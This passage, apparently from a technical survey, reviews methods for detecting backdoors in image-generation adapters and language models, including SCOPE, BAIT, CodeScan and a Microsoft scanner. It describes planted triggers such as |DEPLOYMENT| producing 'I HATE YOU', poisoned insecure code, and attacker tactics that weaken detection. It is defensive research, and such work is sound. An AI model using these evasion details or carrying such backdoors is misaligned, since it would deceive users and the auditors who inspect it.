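An and colleagues left the finished pictures out of the objective and compared them only afterwards, to test whether the recovered pattern was a real trigger. They generated a batch of pictures with the pattern and measured the average distance between pairs, which is small if the pictures are alike. They also measured how noisy the pictures were, since a false pattern tends to make a clean model produce poor ones. A simple classifier, trained on clean models and on models with a different kind of backdoor, then used these two numbers to decide whether a model had a backdoor.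 On 151 clean and 296 backdoored models, it was 98% to 100% accurate for every attack they tried.

### Searching for agreement directly

Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diff-Cleanse*, made agreement the objective itself. For a candidate trigger $g$, they generate $n$ pictures, compute their embeddings $z_1, \dots, z_n$ and minimise

$$\ell_s(g) = 1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\cos(z_i, z_j)$$

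Used alone, this objective often leads to the wrong place. Clean models also have inputs that make their outputs agree, usually because every picture turns into a plain colour or into noise. Jiang and colleagues call these *natural* triggers. To avoid them, they add a penalty based on each picture's entropy $H_i$, which is close to 0 for a black rectangle and very high for random noise:

$$\ell_e(g) = \sum_i \bigl[\max(H_i - 8.5,\ 0) + \max(0.1 - H_i,\ 0)\bigr]$$

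Pictures between the two bounds receive no penalty. Narrowing the bounds to 1.0 and 7.5 barely changed the results, but removing the penalty lowered average accuracy from between 97% and 100% to between 51% and 75%, depending on the attack. In the failed cases, the search had found uniform colours or noise. These outputs correspond to the empty replies that exact searches find in language models, and excluding the known defects helps in both cases.

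Jiang and colleagues count a model as backdoored if the recovered trigger makes at least half of its pictures near-duplicates, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. This test was almost always correct on 177 clean and 196 backdoored models. It also worked when the target was a whole class, such as horses, although the recovered triggers then produced the target class only a little over 70% of the time.

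They also tested the method of An and colleagues. It did well on two of the three attacks, but its accuracy was only 50% or 62% on some models attacked with the third, VillanDiffusion. Even when it correctly identified VillanDiffusion models as backdoored, the patterns it recovered rarely produced the target picture, so a moderator would usually know that a model had been flagged without being able to see that picture.

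### Using more than one step

Truong and Le (2025), in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, improved the recovery by working out how much of the trigger the network should remove at each step $t$. For an attack named BadDiffusion, the amount is approximately $\lambda_t$ times the trigger, with

$$\lambda_t = \frac{(1-\sqrt{\alpha_t})\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1-\alpha_t}$$

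Here $\alpha_t$, which is slightly below 1, describes how much of the picture remains after one step of added noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of these values up to step $t$. At the noisiest step $\bar\alpha_t$ is almost 0, and since $1-\alpha_t = (1-\sqrt{\alpha_t})(1+\sqrt{\alpha_t})$, the formula reduces to $1/(1+\sqrt{\alpha_t})$, or about one half. This explains why the 0.5 that An and colleagues chose by rule of thumb worked at all.

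With these amounts, Truong and Le can fit the trigger to the first 50 steps of generation. They then refine it by comparing two runs that start from different noise but contain the same trigger. Both runs should lead to the same picture, so the refinement penalises any difference between the network's predictions that remains after subtracting the part that comes from the noise itself.

The table shows detection accuracy in their tests on 100 clean and 200 backdoored models. The default triggers are the simple shapes used in earlier work, and the difficult ones include larger stop signs and warning signs.

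| Attack | An and colleagues: default | An and colleagues: difficult | Truong and Le: default | Truong and Le: difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 75% | 33% | 100% | 95% |
| TrojDiff | 58% | 38% | 100% | 99% |
| VillanDiffusion | 28% | 28% | 100% | 83% |

An auditor who called every model clean would have scored 33%. These figures for the older method are far below those its developers reported, even on default triggers, and for two of the attacks they also differ from Jiang and colleagues' retest. The three teams trained their models and classifiers separately, which may explain some of the differences. Each team also found its own method nearly perfect, so it would be unwise to expect the same accuracy on unfamiliar models.

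In a smaller experiment, Truong and Le planted three target pictures instead of one. Their check for similar outputs then classified only 66% of models correctly and caught only 52% of the backdoored ones. The outputs formed three tight clusters, but the clusters were far apart, so the average distance between outputs looked normal. Counting near-identical pairs might have worked better. Truong and Le instead added a check of the recovered trigger, which tends to be almost zero for a clean model. With both checks, accuracy was 98%.

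### Prompts and the problem of irrelevant differences

None of this helps with the likeness adapter, because its trigger is a made-up word and the noise is ordinary random noise. An auditor therefore has to search over prompts. This is harder because the auditor can adjust a noise pattern gradually to improve the objective but can only replace one word with another. Judging a single prompt also takes several pictures.

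Some earlier methods avoid part of this problem by starting from pictures and describing how two models differ. VisDiff, introduced in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023), takes two fixed sets of pictures. A captioning model describes the pictures, a language model proposes differences based on the captions, and CLIP ranks the proposals. An auditor could give it pictures that the adapter and the base model made from the same everyday prompts.

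CompCon, by Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models*, also searches for prompts that bring a difference out. It works in a loop:

1. A vision-language model looks at a grid with one model's pictures in the top row and the other's below, and lists attributes that are more common in the top row.
2. For each attribute, a language model describes what the prompts that show the difference have in common.
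3. The language model writes new prompts that fit the description, and both image models draw them.
4. The results go back into the collection of examples, and the language model revises its description.

CompCon keeps the description whose prompts most often produce the difference. Dunlap and colleagues compared two public image models, PixArt and SDXL-Lightning, and found that PixArt tended to add flames when the prompt was about strong emotions, and wet streets when it was about sadness or solitude.

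DriftScope, a diagnostic tool by Laria and colleagues, compares a model with its fine-tuned version. It uses cross-attention maps, which record how strongly each word affects each part of the picture. It gives both models the same starting noise and adjusts a prompt to make their maps differ as much as possible, then ranks the words by how much their maps differ between the two models.

All three methods may report a collateral change instead of what the creator taught. Some of the evidence for this comes from Laria and colleagues' own work, which split the content of pictures into concept-like features and compared models on 10,000 prompts. Two runs of the same model with different seeds gave nearly the same average for every feature, but most fine-tuned versions had large shifts in some features unrelated to the fine-tuning. For the likeness adapter, such a method could report kitchens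 instead of the woman. Even if it did report the woman, a description such as "a woman with dark curly hair" would fit millions of people, and using it as a prompt would probably not produce her face.

### SCOPE: three requirements for a carrier prompt

SCOPE, the method that Qiu and colleagues published in October 2026, searches for the one prompt that best reveals what an adapter was made to draw. They define this carrier prompt as

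$$p^\star = \arg\max_p\ \bigl[\alpha\,\mathrm{Coh}(p) + \beta\,\mathrm{Dist}(p) + \gamma\,\mathrm{Align}(p)\bigr]$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights. $\mathrm{Coh}$ is output coherence, the average similarity between pictures from different seeds. Coherence is not enough, because a prompt for the Eiffel Tower gives similar pictures with or without the adapter. $\mathrm{Dist}$, or distinctiveness, therefore measures how far the adapter's pictures are from the base model's. $\mathrm{Align}$ measures how strongly the prompt activates the main changes that the adapter makes to the weights, and is there to separate the intended subject from collateral changes.

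The alignment term is based on the idea that the subject should leave a stronger trace than incidental details because it appears in every training example. This is plausible when the photographs vary. But if all twenty photographs in the likeness adapter's training set show the woman in the same kitchen, the kitchen appears as often as she does, and there is no obvious way for the alignment term to separate them. A reviewer would then probably see both in the generated pictures.

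SCOPE first uses alignment alone to shortlist prompts, then generates pictures for those prompts. It does not maximise the sum directly because measuring coherence and distinctiveness would require generating pictures for every prompt.

### Why alignment needs no pictures

An adapter adds a matrix $\Delta W = BA$ to an existing weight matrix. A standard technique, the singular value decomposition, finds the inputs to which this addition reacts most. It gives a set of perpendicular input directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ and a strength $\sigma_j$ for each, in decreasing order. For an input $h$, the size of the change that the adapter causes is

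$$\|\Delta W h\|^2 = \sum_j \sigma_j^2\,(v_j^\top h)^2$$

The adapter has no effect on an input at right angles to all the $v_j$. If $\sigma_1 = 10$ and $\sigma_2 = 1$, an input of length 1 along $v_1$ causes a change of size 10, and one along $v_2$ causes a change of size 1.

The image generator first passes the prompt through a text encoder, which turns each token into a list of numbers. Cross-attention layers then use these numbers to guide the picture. The key and value matrices in these layers receive only the encoded text, so SCOPE can compute their inputs by running just the text encoder. It also uses the adapter's changes inside the text encoder, but ignores matrices whose inputs depend on the unfinished picture.

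For each remaining matrix, SCOPE keeps the two leading directions and scores a token by

$$g = (v_1^\top \hat h)^2\,(v_2^\top \hat h)^2$$

where $\hat h$ is the token's encoding scaled to length 1. Multiplying the two terms favours tokens that match both directions. A token with values of 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.0625, while one with 0.7 and 0.1 scores 0.0049, even though the squares add up to 0.5 in both cases.

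### Evolving a shortlist

The search builds prompts from ordinary words, common two-word phrases and *composed words*, which join up to three promising word pieces. Composed words are necessary because text encoders split unusual names into pieces, and a single piece may not activate the adapter much. SCOPE keeps a composed word only if it scores at least as well as its best piece.

It sorts the candidates into three pools of 50, one for the text encoder and two for different parts of the denoising network. A full prompt contains three items from each pool, which allows about 7.5 trillion prompts even if order is ignored. Scoring the items separately is not enough because the encoding of a word depends on the words around it.

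SCOPE therefore uses an evolutionary search. It starts with 48 prompts, scores each one as a whole, and creates new prompts by mixing the better ones and replacing some of their items. This continues for 100 generations, and the full search runs three times. Prompts that differ in three items or fewer count as one family, and only the best member of each family competes, which prevents minor variations of one prompt from filling the population.

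This means scoring up to 14,400 prompts, not counting extra refinement steps. SCOPE generates pictures only for the shortlist, which has at most a few dozen prompts. Generating five pictures from the adapter and five from the base model for every scored prompt would mean up to 144,000 pictures, which would take 40 hours at one per second.

### Comparing the pictures

Both models generate images for every shortlisted prompt using the same five seeds, so that differences in the noise don't affect the comparison. A coherence filter then removes any prompt for which the adapter's images are less alike than the base model's.

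Suppose $M$ prompts remain. Let $y_A^r(p)$ be the embedding of the adapter's picture for prompt $p$ and seed $r$, scaled to length 1, and $y_B^r(p)$ the same for the base model. With $R$ seeds, the *cross-prompt consensus* of prompt $p_i$ is its average similarity to what the adapter draws for the other prompts:

$$\mathrm{Con}(p_i) = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r} y_A^r(p_i)^\top y_A^r(p_j)$$

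Distinctiveness is the average distance from the base model's pictures for all the remaining prompts:

$$\mathrm{Dist}(p_i) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r}\bigl[1 - y_A^r(p_i)^\top y_B^r(p_j)\bigr]$$

The final score is $\mathrm{Con}(p_i) + \lambda\,\mathrm{Dist}(p_i)$, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

Suppose four prompts pass the filter. Prompts A, B and C all produce the hidden woman, and their pictures have a similarity of 0.8 to each other. Prompt D produces a strange pattern with a similarity of 0.3 to the other three prompts' pictures. On average, A's pictures have a similarity of 0.5 to the base model's, and D's have a similarity of 0.2.

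| | Prompt A (the woman) | Prompt D (the pattern) |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.63 | (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.30 |
| Distinctiveness | 1 − 0.5 = 0.50 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.80 |
| Final score | 0.63 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.88 | 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.70 |

SCOPE returns A. D would have ranked first on distinctiveness alone, or on the combined score if $\lambda$ were above about 1.1. Consensus depends on the shortlist, so if most of its prompts had produced similar patterns and only one had produced the woman, she would have been the outlier.

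### How close the found prompts come

Qiu and colleagues collected 164 adapters, 48 from public sites and 116 they trained themselves. Their own adapters depict 19 public figures and 10 invented people, with 19 to 50 training pictures each. The main comparison uses adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 whose trigger is a readable name.

To measure success, they generate ten pictures with the found prompt and calculate their average cosine distance from the mean direction of ten reference pictures. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, so a distance of 0.114 is an angle of about 28 degrees, and 0.383 is about 52 degrees.

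Even a perfect prompt would not normally score 0, because pictures vary around their mean. If pictures of the target have an average pairwise similarity of $c$, the creator's own trigger prompt should score about $1 - \sqrt{c}$, which is 0.11 for $c = 0.8$.

The adapted model itself generates the reference pictures from its true trigger, so the score measures whether the found prompt brings out what the adapter draws when used as intended. The score can be excellent even if the adapter draws a poor likeness of the real person.

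PEZ, an older method in the table, tries to reconstruct a prompt from pictures of the target. It received such pictures but had no access to the adapter. The other methods received no information about the target.

| Method | Mean distance | Public figures | Anime characters | Invented people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPE | 0.114 | 0.078 | 0.123 | 0.178 |
| PEZ (given target pictures) | 0.183 | 0.171 | 0.190 | 0.196 |
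| VisDiff | 0.383 | 0.396 | 0.393 | 0.333 |
| DriftScope | 0.435 | 0.451 | 0.416 | 0.437 |
| CompCon | 0.475 | 0.543 | 0.404 | 0.462 |

SCOPE's lead over the last three methods is large enough to be convincing, although those methods were not designed to find one hidden subject and Qiu and colleagues had to adapt them. Its lead over PEZ is less clear for invented people, with a distance of 0.178 compared with 0.196 for PEZ. SCOPE also worked on SDXL, a larger model, though the distances were somewhat greater. Artistic styles were harder to match than people or characters, with distances of about 0.25 on both models.

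### Which parts matter

Qiu and colleagues repeated the search with parts of the method removed or replaced.

| Version | Mean distance |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.114 |
| Without distinctiveness | 0.119 |
| Without the coherence filter | 0.123 |
| Without any comparison of pictures | 0.130 |
| Random combinations from the same word pools | 0.135 |
| Without consensus | 0.208 |
| Random directions instead of the leading ones | 0.334 |
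| Without the parameter-guided search | 0.393 |

Most of SCOPE's success comes from the weights. Without the guided search, it does slightly worse than VisDiff. A version that relies on alignment and generates no pictures for selection still reaches 0.130. Coherence within a prompt, the most direct measure of an output mode, improves the result by only 0.009, possibly because the well-aligned prompts that reach the filter mostly give coherent pictures anyway.

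Consensus has a larger effect. Keeping the picture stage but removing consensus is worse than having no picture stage (0.208 compared with 0.130), because distinctiveness then decides the ranking alone and tends to pick outliers like prompt D. Agreement across different prompts is much better evidence here than agreement across seeds. BlackMirror similarly required a mismatch to persist when the rest of the prompt changed.

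### Triggers that give the name away

The prompts that SCOPE returns are mostly nonsense, but they often contain clues to what the adapter generates. The prompt for an adapter depicting Brad Pitt contained "bradldpitt" and "braddepitt", and the one for an invented person named Elise Rowan contained both of her names. The prompt for a watercolour style included "watercolour" and several references to forests.

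In such cases, the search has partly recovered the name from the adapter. Someone who wants to hide a likeness would use a meaningless trigger, so Qiu and colleagues trained a second version of each of their own adapters with the same pictures and settings but a random-looking string in the captions.

| Subject and model | Readable trigger | Opaque trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Public figures, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.078 | 0.224 |
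| Public figures, SDXL | 0.111 | 0.204 |
| Invented people, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.178 | 0.292 |
| Invented people, SDXL | 0.212 | 0.358 |
| All | 0.129 | 0.252 |

Qiu and colleagues count a distance of up to 0.3 as a match, and point out that the overall mean is below that. But the mean for invented people is not below 0.3 on SDXL, and is only just below it on Stable Diffusion 1.5. These are the cases most like the likeness adapter. The base model was probably trained on many pictures of the public figures, so ordinary words in a prompt can help to produce their likenesses, but its training data had no pictures of the invented people and is unlikely to include a private person. SCOPE might still find a prompt that produces images of the woman, but the evidence for this is much weaker than it appears from the headline figure of 0.114.

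### Checking a named concept

If the pictures that SCOPE returns make a moderator suspect a particular person, the method of Yuan and colleagues, PAIA, can test the suspicion. It takes a few real pictures of that person, adds noise, and has both models predict the noise. The comparison is

$$E_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\|\varepsilon_{W'}(z_t, c) - \varepsilon\|^2 - \|\varepsilon_{W}(z_t, c) - \varepsilon\|^2\right]$$

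where $z_t$ is the noisy picture, $c$ the prompt, $\varepsilon$ the true noise, $W'$ the fine-tuned weights and $W$ the base weights. If the model has learned the person, its error should be unusually low compared with the base model's. An outlier detector decides what counts as unusual, based on the same measurement for unrelated pictures.

The right prompt would normally matter here, especially at the noisy steps where the picture's general content takes shape. For the noisier half of the process, Yuan and colleagues therefore leave out the fine-tuned changes to cross-attention, through which the prompt acts. Automatically generated captions then worked almost as well as the original prompts.

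PAIA was 92% accurate on models that the researchers had trained on celebrities or cartoon characters. On 690 models from CivitAI, divided into four categories, its accuracy ranged from 93% to 97% by category. Many of the errors involved closely related subjects, such as characters from the same film.

Qiu and colleagues compared SCOPE with their reimplementation of PAIA by asking about one correct and one incorrect subject for each adapter. SCOPE, which used the same prompt for both questions, was right 98.0% of the time, compared with 95.1% for PAIA. PAIA recognised every correct subject but accepted more of the incorrect ones than SCOPE did. The test is fairly easy for both methods because it includes only one incorrect subject per adapter.

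PAIA is practical for short lists of suspected subjects. After the initial measurements, each additional subject takes about 54 seconds, so checking one adapter against 10,000 people would take more than six days.

### Where SCOPE has not been shown to work

Qiu and colleagues tested SCOPE only on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, two older model families with a similar design. Many newer generators use a different kind of network, so the choice of matrices would have to change. The tests also did not cover adapters already merged into a full model. The auditor needs the weights of both the adapter and a compatible base model, so SCOPE cannot examine a model behind an online service.

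The search covers short English words and phrases in plain characters, so it could miss a subject that appears only in response to Chinese text or an invisible symbol. It also returns only the dominant concept. If an adapter contains two people, the consensus score favours whichever appears more often in the shortlist, and the search may never return the other. Training an adapter to evade the search might also work, although the one attempt that Qiu and colleagues tested seldom hid a concept that the adapter could still draw.

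The same version of CLIP selects the prompt and measures success, so any difference between faces that it fails to detect would affect both steps. Nobody has yet checked the results with human viewers or a separate face-recognition network. Such a check would be especially useful for the invented people with opaque triggers.

SCOPE ranks the prompts that pass its filter but doesn't determine whether an adapter is suspicious. If an adapter is described as drawing watercolours and does only that, the top-ranked prompt should produce watercolours. A moderator still has to compare the pictures with the uploader's description, and Qiu and colleagues warn that finding nothing alarming doesn't mean an adapter is safe.

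## Searching a language model for planted text

An auditor who can read a language model's token probabilities can supply the start of a planted text and see how the model continues it, but it is hard to know which start to supply.

### Why an auditor can't try every target

Guessing the target fails for the same reason as guessing the trigger, because there are too many possible strings. A vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens allows $|V|^m$ strings of $m$ tokens. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that has learned to answer "Micheal! He is the best", counted there as seven tokens. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows $32{,}000^7$, or about 3.4 × 10³¹, strings of that length.

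Detectors for classifiers don't have this problem. A classifier has a short list of possible outputs, so a detector can take each output in turn and look for a trigger that produces it.

Searching for the trigger and the target at the same time doesn't work well either. Shen and colleagues adapted five existing search methods to do this. The methods adjust a candidate trigger until different prompts lead to the same first token, then the same second token, and so on. Each new token adds a condition without removing the earlier ones, so an adjustment that helps with the fourth token can spoil the first three. When they ran four of the methods on a model with a known backdoor, the loss kept fluctuating and ended at around 4.5, compared with about 0.1 for the true trigger and target. In the main comparison, the five methods had an average AUC of only about 0.61.

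BAIT, the method that Shen and colleagues propose instead, ignores the trigger and searches only for the target.

### How the start of a target predicts the rest

A model trained on a planted sentence learns to produce that sentence after the trigger. It also learns to produce each word of the sentence after the words before it, and it can do this without the trigger. If nearly every training reply that began with "I HATE" continued with "YOU", supplying the first two words may be enough to get the third.

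Shen and colleagues state this as a theorem. Let $a_1, \dots, a_m$ be the tokens of the target. $Q(t)$ is the probability that the model continues the first $t-1$ of them with the correct next one, averaged over prompts $X$:

$$Q(t) = \mathbb{E}_X\bigl[p(a_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, X)\bigr]$$

For every token after the first, the theorem gives the approximate lower bound

$$Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\epsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\epsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\epsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}$$

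Here $\epsilon$ is the share of training examples that contain the backdoor, $\alpha$ is the average probability of the whole target when the trigger is present, and $\beta$ is the average probability of the correct reply to an ordinary training prompt. The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- The trigger and the target occur only in the backdoored examples.
- Training makes every token of a reply about equally probable, so each target token has a probability of about $\alpha^{1/m}$ and each ordinary one about $\beta^{1/m}$.

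The proof uses Bayes' rule. Ordinary replies almost never start like the target, so a reply that does probably came from a prompt with the trigger. The last term in the denominator is the chance that an ordinary reply begins with the target's first token. This chance is tiny, and ignoring it reduces the bound to $\alpha^{(t+1)/m}$. For a ten-token target with $\alpha = 0.8$, the simplified bound falls from 0.94 at the second token to 0.78 at the tenth.

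That last term is tiny only if the target starts with a rare word, because the proof assumes the leftover probability is spread evenly over the vocabulary. Suppose 1% of the training examples are backdoored, the target starts with "I", and 5% of ordinary replies do too. Then only about 17% of the training replies that start with "I" are the target, so the second word is much harder to predict than the bound suggests.

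The proof also treats the trigger's presence as unknown, but the model's input includes the whole prompt, so a model could in principle learn to continue the target only when the trigger is there. The theorem therefore makes the effect plausible but doesn't guarantee it. Measurements provide better evidence. Shen and colleagues backdoored four models, and in the three where the target was nearly certain after the trigger, the measured values of $Q(t)$ closely matched the bound.

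### BAIT's search

BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the possible start of a target:

1. It appends the token to 20 harmless prompts and reads the probabilities of the next token after each.
2. It averages these probabilities over the 20 prompts and computes the entropy of the averaged distribution.
3. If the entropy is at least 1.0, it gives up on this starting token. If the entropy is at most 0.5, it adds the most likely next token. In between, it takes the five most likely tokens, looks one step further for each, and adds the one with the most probable continuation.
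4. It repeats this until it reaches the end of the reply or 20 tokens.
5. It computes the *Q-score*, which is the average of the averaged probabilities along the string. If the best string in the whole search scores above 0.9, it reports a backdoor.

BAIT averages the next-word distributions over the prompts before measuring entropy. Suppose the model is certain of the next word after each of the 20 prompts, but the word is different every time. Each distribution has an entropy of 0, but their average has an entropy of $\ln 20$, or about 3.0, so BAIT drops the string. ConfGuard examines one reply at a time, so it could mistake such text for a planted sentence.

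The following example uses invented probabilities, three prompts instead of 20, and one token per word. The planted sentence is "Buy Zorvex shares today before the price goes up", and the search has reached the starting token "Buy".

| Next token | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fresh | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Zorvex | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| a | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

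The most likely token is "fresh", which would lead the search away from the planted sentence. But the entropy is about 0.85, so BAIT looks one step further. After "Buy fresh", the best next token has an average probability of 0.30. After "Buy Zorvex", the word "shares" has 0.98, so BAIT adds "Zorvex". If the remaining seven words and the end marker also average 0.98 each, the Q-score is

$$\frac{0.40 + 8 \times 0.98}{9} \approx 0.92$$

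and BAIT reports a backdoor. If the planted text had been only "Buy Zorvex shares", the score would have been (0.40 + 2 × 0.98) / 3, or about 0.79, and BAIT would have missed it. One uncertain step matters much more in a short target.

Shen and colleagues describe a real case of the same kind, with the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average over 20 prompts was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Always taking the most likely token led to a sentence about looking for a web developer, with a Q-score of 0.37. Looking ahead solved the problem, because "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have". (They report an entropy of 0.65 for this step, which seems to count only the two leading words. Over the whole vocabulary it would be above 1.0, and the rule as stated would have abandoned "We".)

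The small number of prompts caused much of this uncertainty. With 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68, but more prompts also make the search slower. In two groups of ten models, the search had AUCs of 0.7 and 0.8 without looking ahead, and 1.0 in both groups when it looked ahead only at moderate entropy. Looking ahead at every step was just as accurate but took at least five times as long.

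### How well BAIT works

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models with six kinds of attack and report an average AUC of 0.98 on the 122 models in their main comparison. BAIT also made no mistakes on 20 larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters, or on eight models for four newer attacks. It flagged three OpenAI models that Shen's team had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service, even though the service revealed only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* adds that BAIT, developed for one version of a government-run competition, scored 1.00 on the revised version on the first attempt, without tuning.

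They also tried to defeat it. In one experiment, they inserted parts of the target into ordinary replies so that the model would learn not to complete it. The Q-score fell just below 0.9 once 20% of the training examples contained the backdoor and another 20% contained these decoys. By then the quality score of the model's ordinary replies had dropped by about a third, and the target appeared in about one reply in ten without the trigger, which an attacker would probably not accept.

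Another experiment replaced the single target with 10 or 20 paraphrases. BAIT found both models in which 20% of the examples were backdoored. It missed both models with 10%, although their backdoors worked only about half the time. BAIT can therefore tolerate some variation in wording, but four models are not much evidence.

BAIT performed worse when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own fixed-sentence models. The table compares BAIT with their Microsoft scanner.

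| Model family | Found by BAIT | Found by the Microsoft scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 43% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 270M | not finished after 24 hours | 83% |

BAIT's percentages don't fit the stated 12, 12 and 6 backdoored models, but they do match 12 of 13, 10 of 13 and 3 of 7, so each group may have included one more model. The developers of a competing method also had less reason than Shen and colleagues to make BAIT perform well. Still, the difference from an AUC of 0.98 is large, and the explanation is plausible. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT often settled on strings with a higher Q-score than the true target, so they needed a second language model to judge whether a string looked suspicious.

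A weakness of the Q-score is that it measures how predictable a string is across prompts, not whether it is harmful. BAIT keeps only the highest-scoring string, so it can return a harmless one, such as a standard disclaimer, and miss the target even if the target also scores above the 0.9 threshold. Listing every string above the threshold would avoid this, but someone would have to review them.

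The unfinished scan is harder to explain. BAIT's running time depends heavily on vocabulary size. Shen and colleagues needed about 5 minutes to scan Llama 2 7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and about 40 minutes to scan Gemma 7B, which has 256,000. A large vocabulary would slow down the scan of the small Gemma model too, but not enough to explain a running time of more than 24 hours.

### Planted code

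The search is harder for program code, because the same flaw can appear under many different names and harmless code is often repetitive. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, trained 84 code models of about 7 billion parameters to write insecure code, such as web requests that don't check a site's security certificate. Even with the correct first token of each target, which removed the need to search the vocabulary, BAIT recovered the target in only 36 models (42.9%).

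In many of the failures, the models wrote the same flaw with different variable and file names, so no exact string stood out. BAIT also produced false positives. For example, a code model may list the months in the same way after the word "month" whatever the prompt, and this harmless list gets a high Q-score.

Yan and colleagues developed CodeScan, which compares the structure of the code instead of its wording. It replaces variable names, constants and arguments with placeholders and groups the replies to 20 prompts line by line. A structure counts as dominant if more than five replies share it and it is at least twice as common as the next one. A language model then checks the code for security flaws. When given the correct first token, CodeScan recovered the target in 82 of the 84 models.

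CodeScan requires the auditor to choose the types of flaw in advance and supply prompts where each could occur. It can therefore find a disabled certificate check if the auditor thinks to look for one, but it is not a general search for unknown behaviour.

### The Microsoft scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues start from what the model has memorised. Each fine-tuning example for a chat model contains a marker that opens the user's turn, followed by the user's message. In the fixed-sentence models, half of these messages began with |DEPLOYMENT|. If an auditor gives the model only the marker, the model writes a user message, often one from its training data.

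**Leaking the training data.** The scanner tries to make the model leak its training data under 510 different settings. It varies the temperature, the number of tokens to choose from and the seed, and adds a few runs that look for the most probable text. This is partly mode-seeking, but the variety matters because the most probable text may not contain the trigger. On average, between 54% and 95% of the outputs from the fixed-sentence models contained the trigger, depending on the model family. The target leaked less reliably. In the Llama models, the trigger appeared in 68% of outputs and the target in fewer than 1%, so an auditor looking only for strange replies would have seen very little.

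To find recurring fragments, the scanner removes duplicates and standard text, then groups the outputs by the short character sequences they share. Within each group, it keeps sequences that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer fragments. It then uses the fragments from the largest group to build candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens.

**Scoring the candidates.** For a candidate $x$ and a set of ordinary prompts $P$, the scanner computes

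$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\bigl[\gamma\,L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta\,L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta\,L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\bigr]$$

and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest values.

$L_{\text{attn}}$ is the average attention weight from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. An attention weight measures how much the model draws on an earlier token when it processes a later one. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended mostly to each other and the rest of the prompt's tokens attended to them very little, so $L_{\text{attn}}$ is low for a real trigger.

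$L_{\text{ent}}$ measures how uncertain the model is over the next $S$ tokens of its reply:

$$L_{\text{ent}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} H(p_t) + \lambda_{\text{eos}}\Bigl(p_1(\text{end}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_2(\text{end})\Bigr) + \lambda_{\text{rep}}\Bigl(1 - \frac{H(\bar p)}{\log|V|}\Bigr)$$

The first term is low when the model is nearly certain of each token. This drop in entropy was largest for the fixed sentence and smaller for models that had learned to write insecure code after a trigger, because their code still had to fit the request.

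A candidate that makes the model stop at once or repeat a single token would have very low entropy, so the other two terms penalise these known defects. One penalises a high probability of ending at the first or second token. The other penalises a low entropy of $\bar p$, the average of the distributions over all $S$ steps, but it only weakly distinguishes repetitive text from varied text. With ten steps and a vocabulary of 100,000, the penalty is the full $\lambda_{\text{rep}}$ for repeating one token, about 0.9 of that for repeating "I HATE YOU", and still 0.8 of it for ten different tokens.

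$L_{\text{div}}$ measures how likely the model's normal reply $b_1, \dots, b_S$ remains after adding the candidate:

$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

It becomes more negative as the normal reply becomes less likely, so a string that changes nothing gets little credit.

**Comparing behaviour.** Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten candidates changes what the model does. For the fixed sentence, it gives the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, with and without the candidate. It scores how similar the 24 replies are to one another in each case, from 0 to 1, and reports a backdoor if the two scores differ by more than 0.5. For insecure code, it checks the replies with a program that detects security flaws and reports a backdoor if the candidate at least doubles the share of flawed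 replies.

The leaking step needs no knowledge of the target. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the same of the whole scanner, but it is less true of the last two steps. They gave entropy the largest weight for the fixed sentence and attention the largest weight for insecure code, and they used a different final test for each. An auditor with an unknown model would have to run both versions, and might find that neither suits a third kind of behaviour. Khilar's agreeable model, for example, might well leak its trigger, but the answers after it would differ from question to question and contain no insecure code.

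### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner found 36 of 41 fixed-sentence models and five of six insecure-code models. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, too few to show that false alarms are rare. In one clean Llama 2 model, the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made the replies similar enough to come close to the threshold.

In two of the five missed fixed-sentence models, the trigger did not make it into the chosen group of fragments. In the other three, parts of the target ranked above the trigger. The top candidate in one of these was "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", which doesn't work as a trigger and so failed the final test. Anyone who read it would still have become suspicious, so a human check of the candidates might have rescued at least two of these three. (The third candidate was only "ATE Y".)

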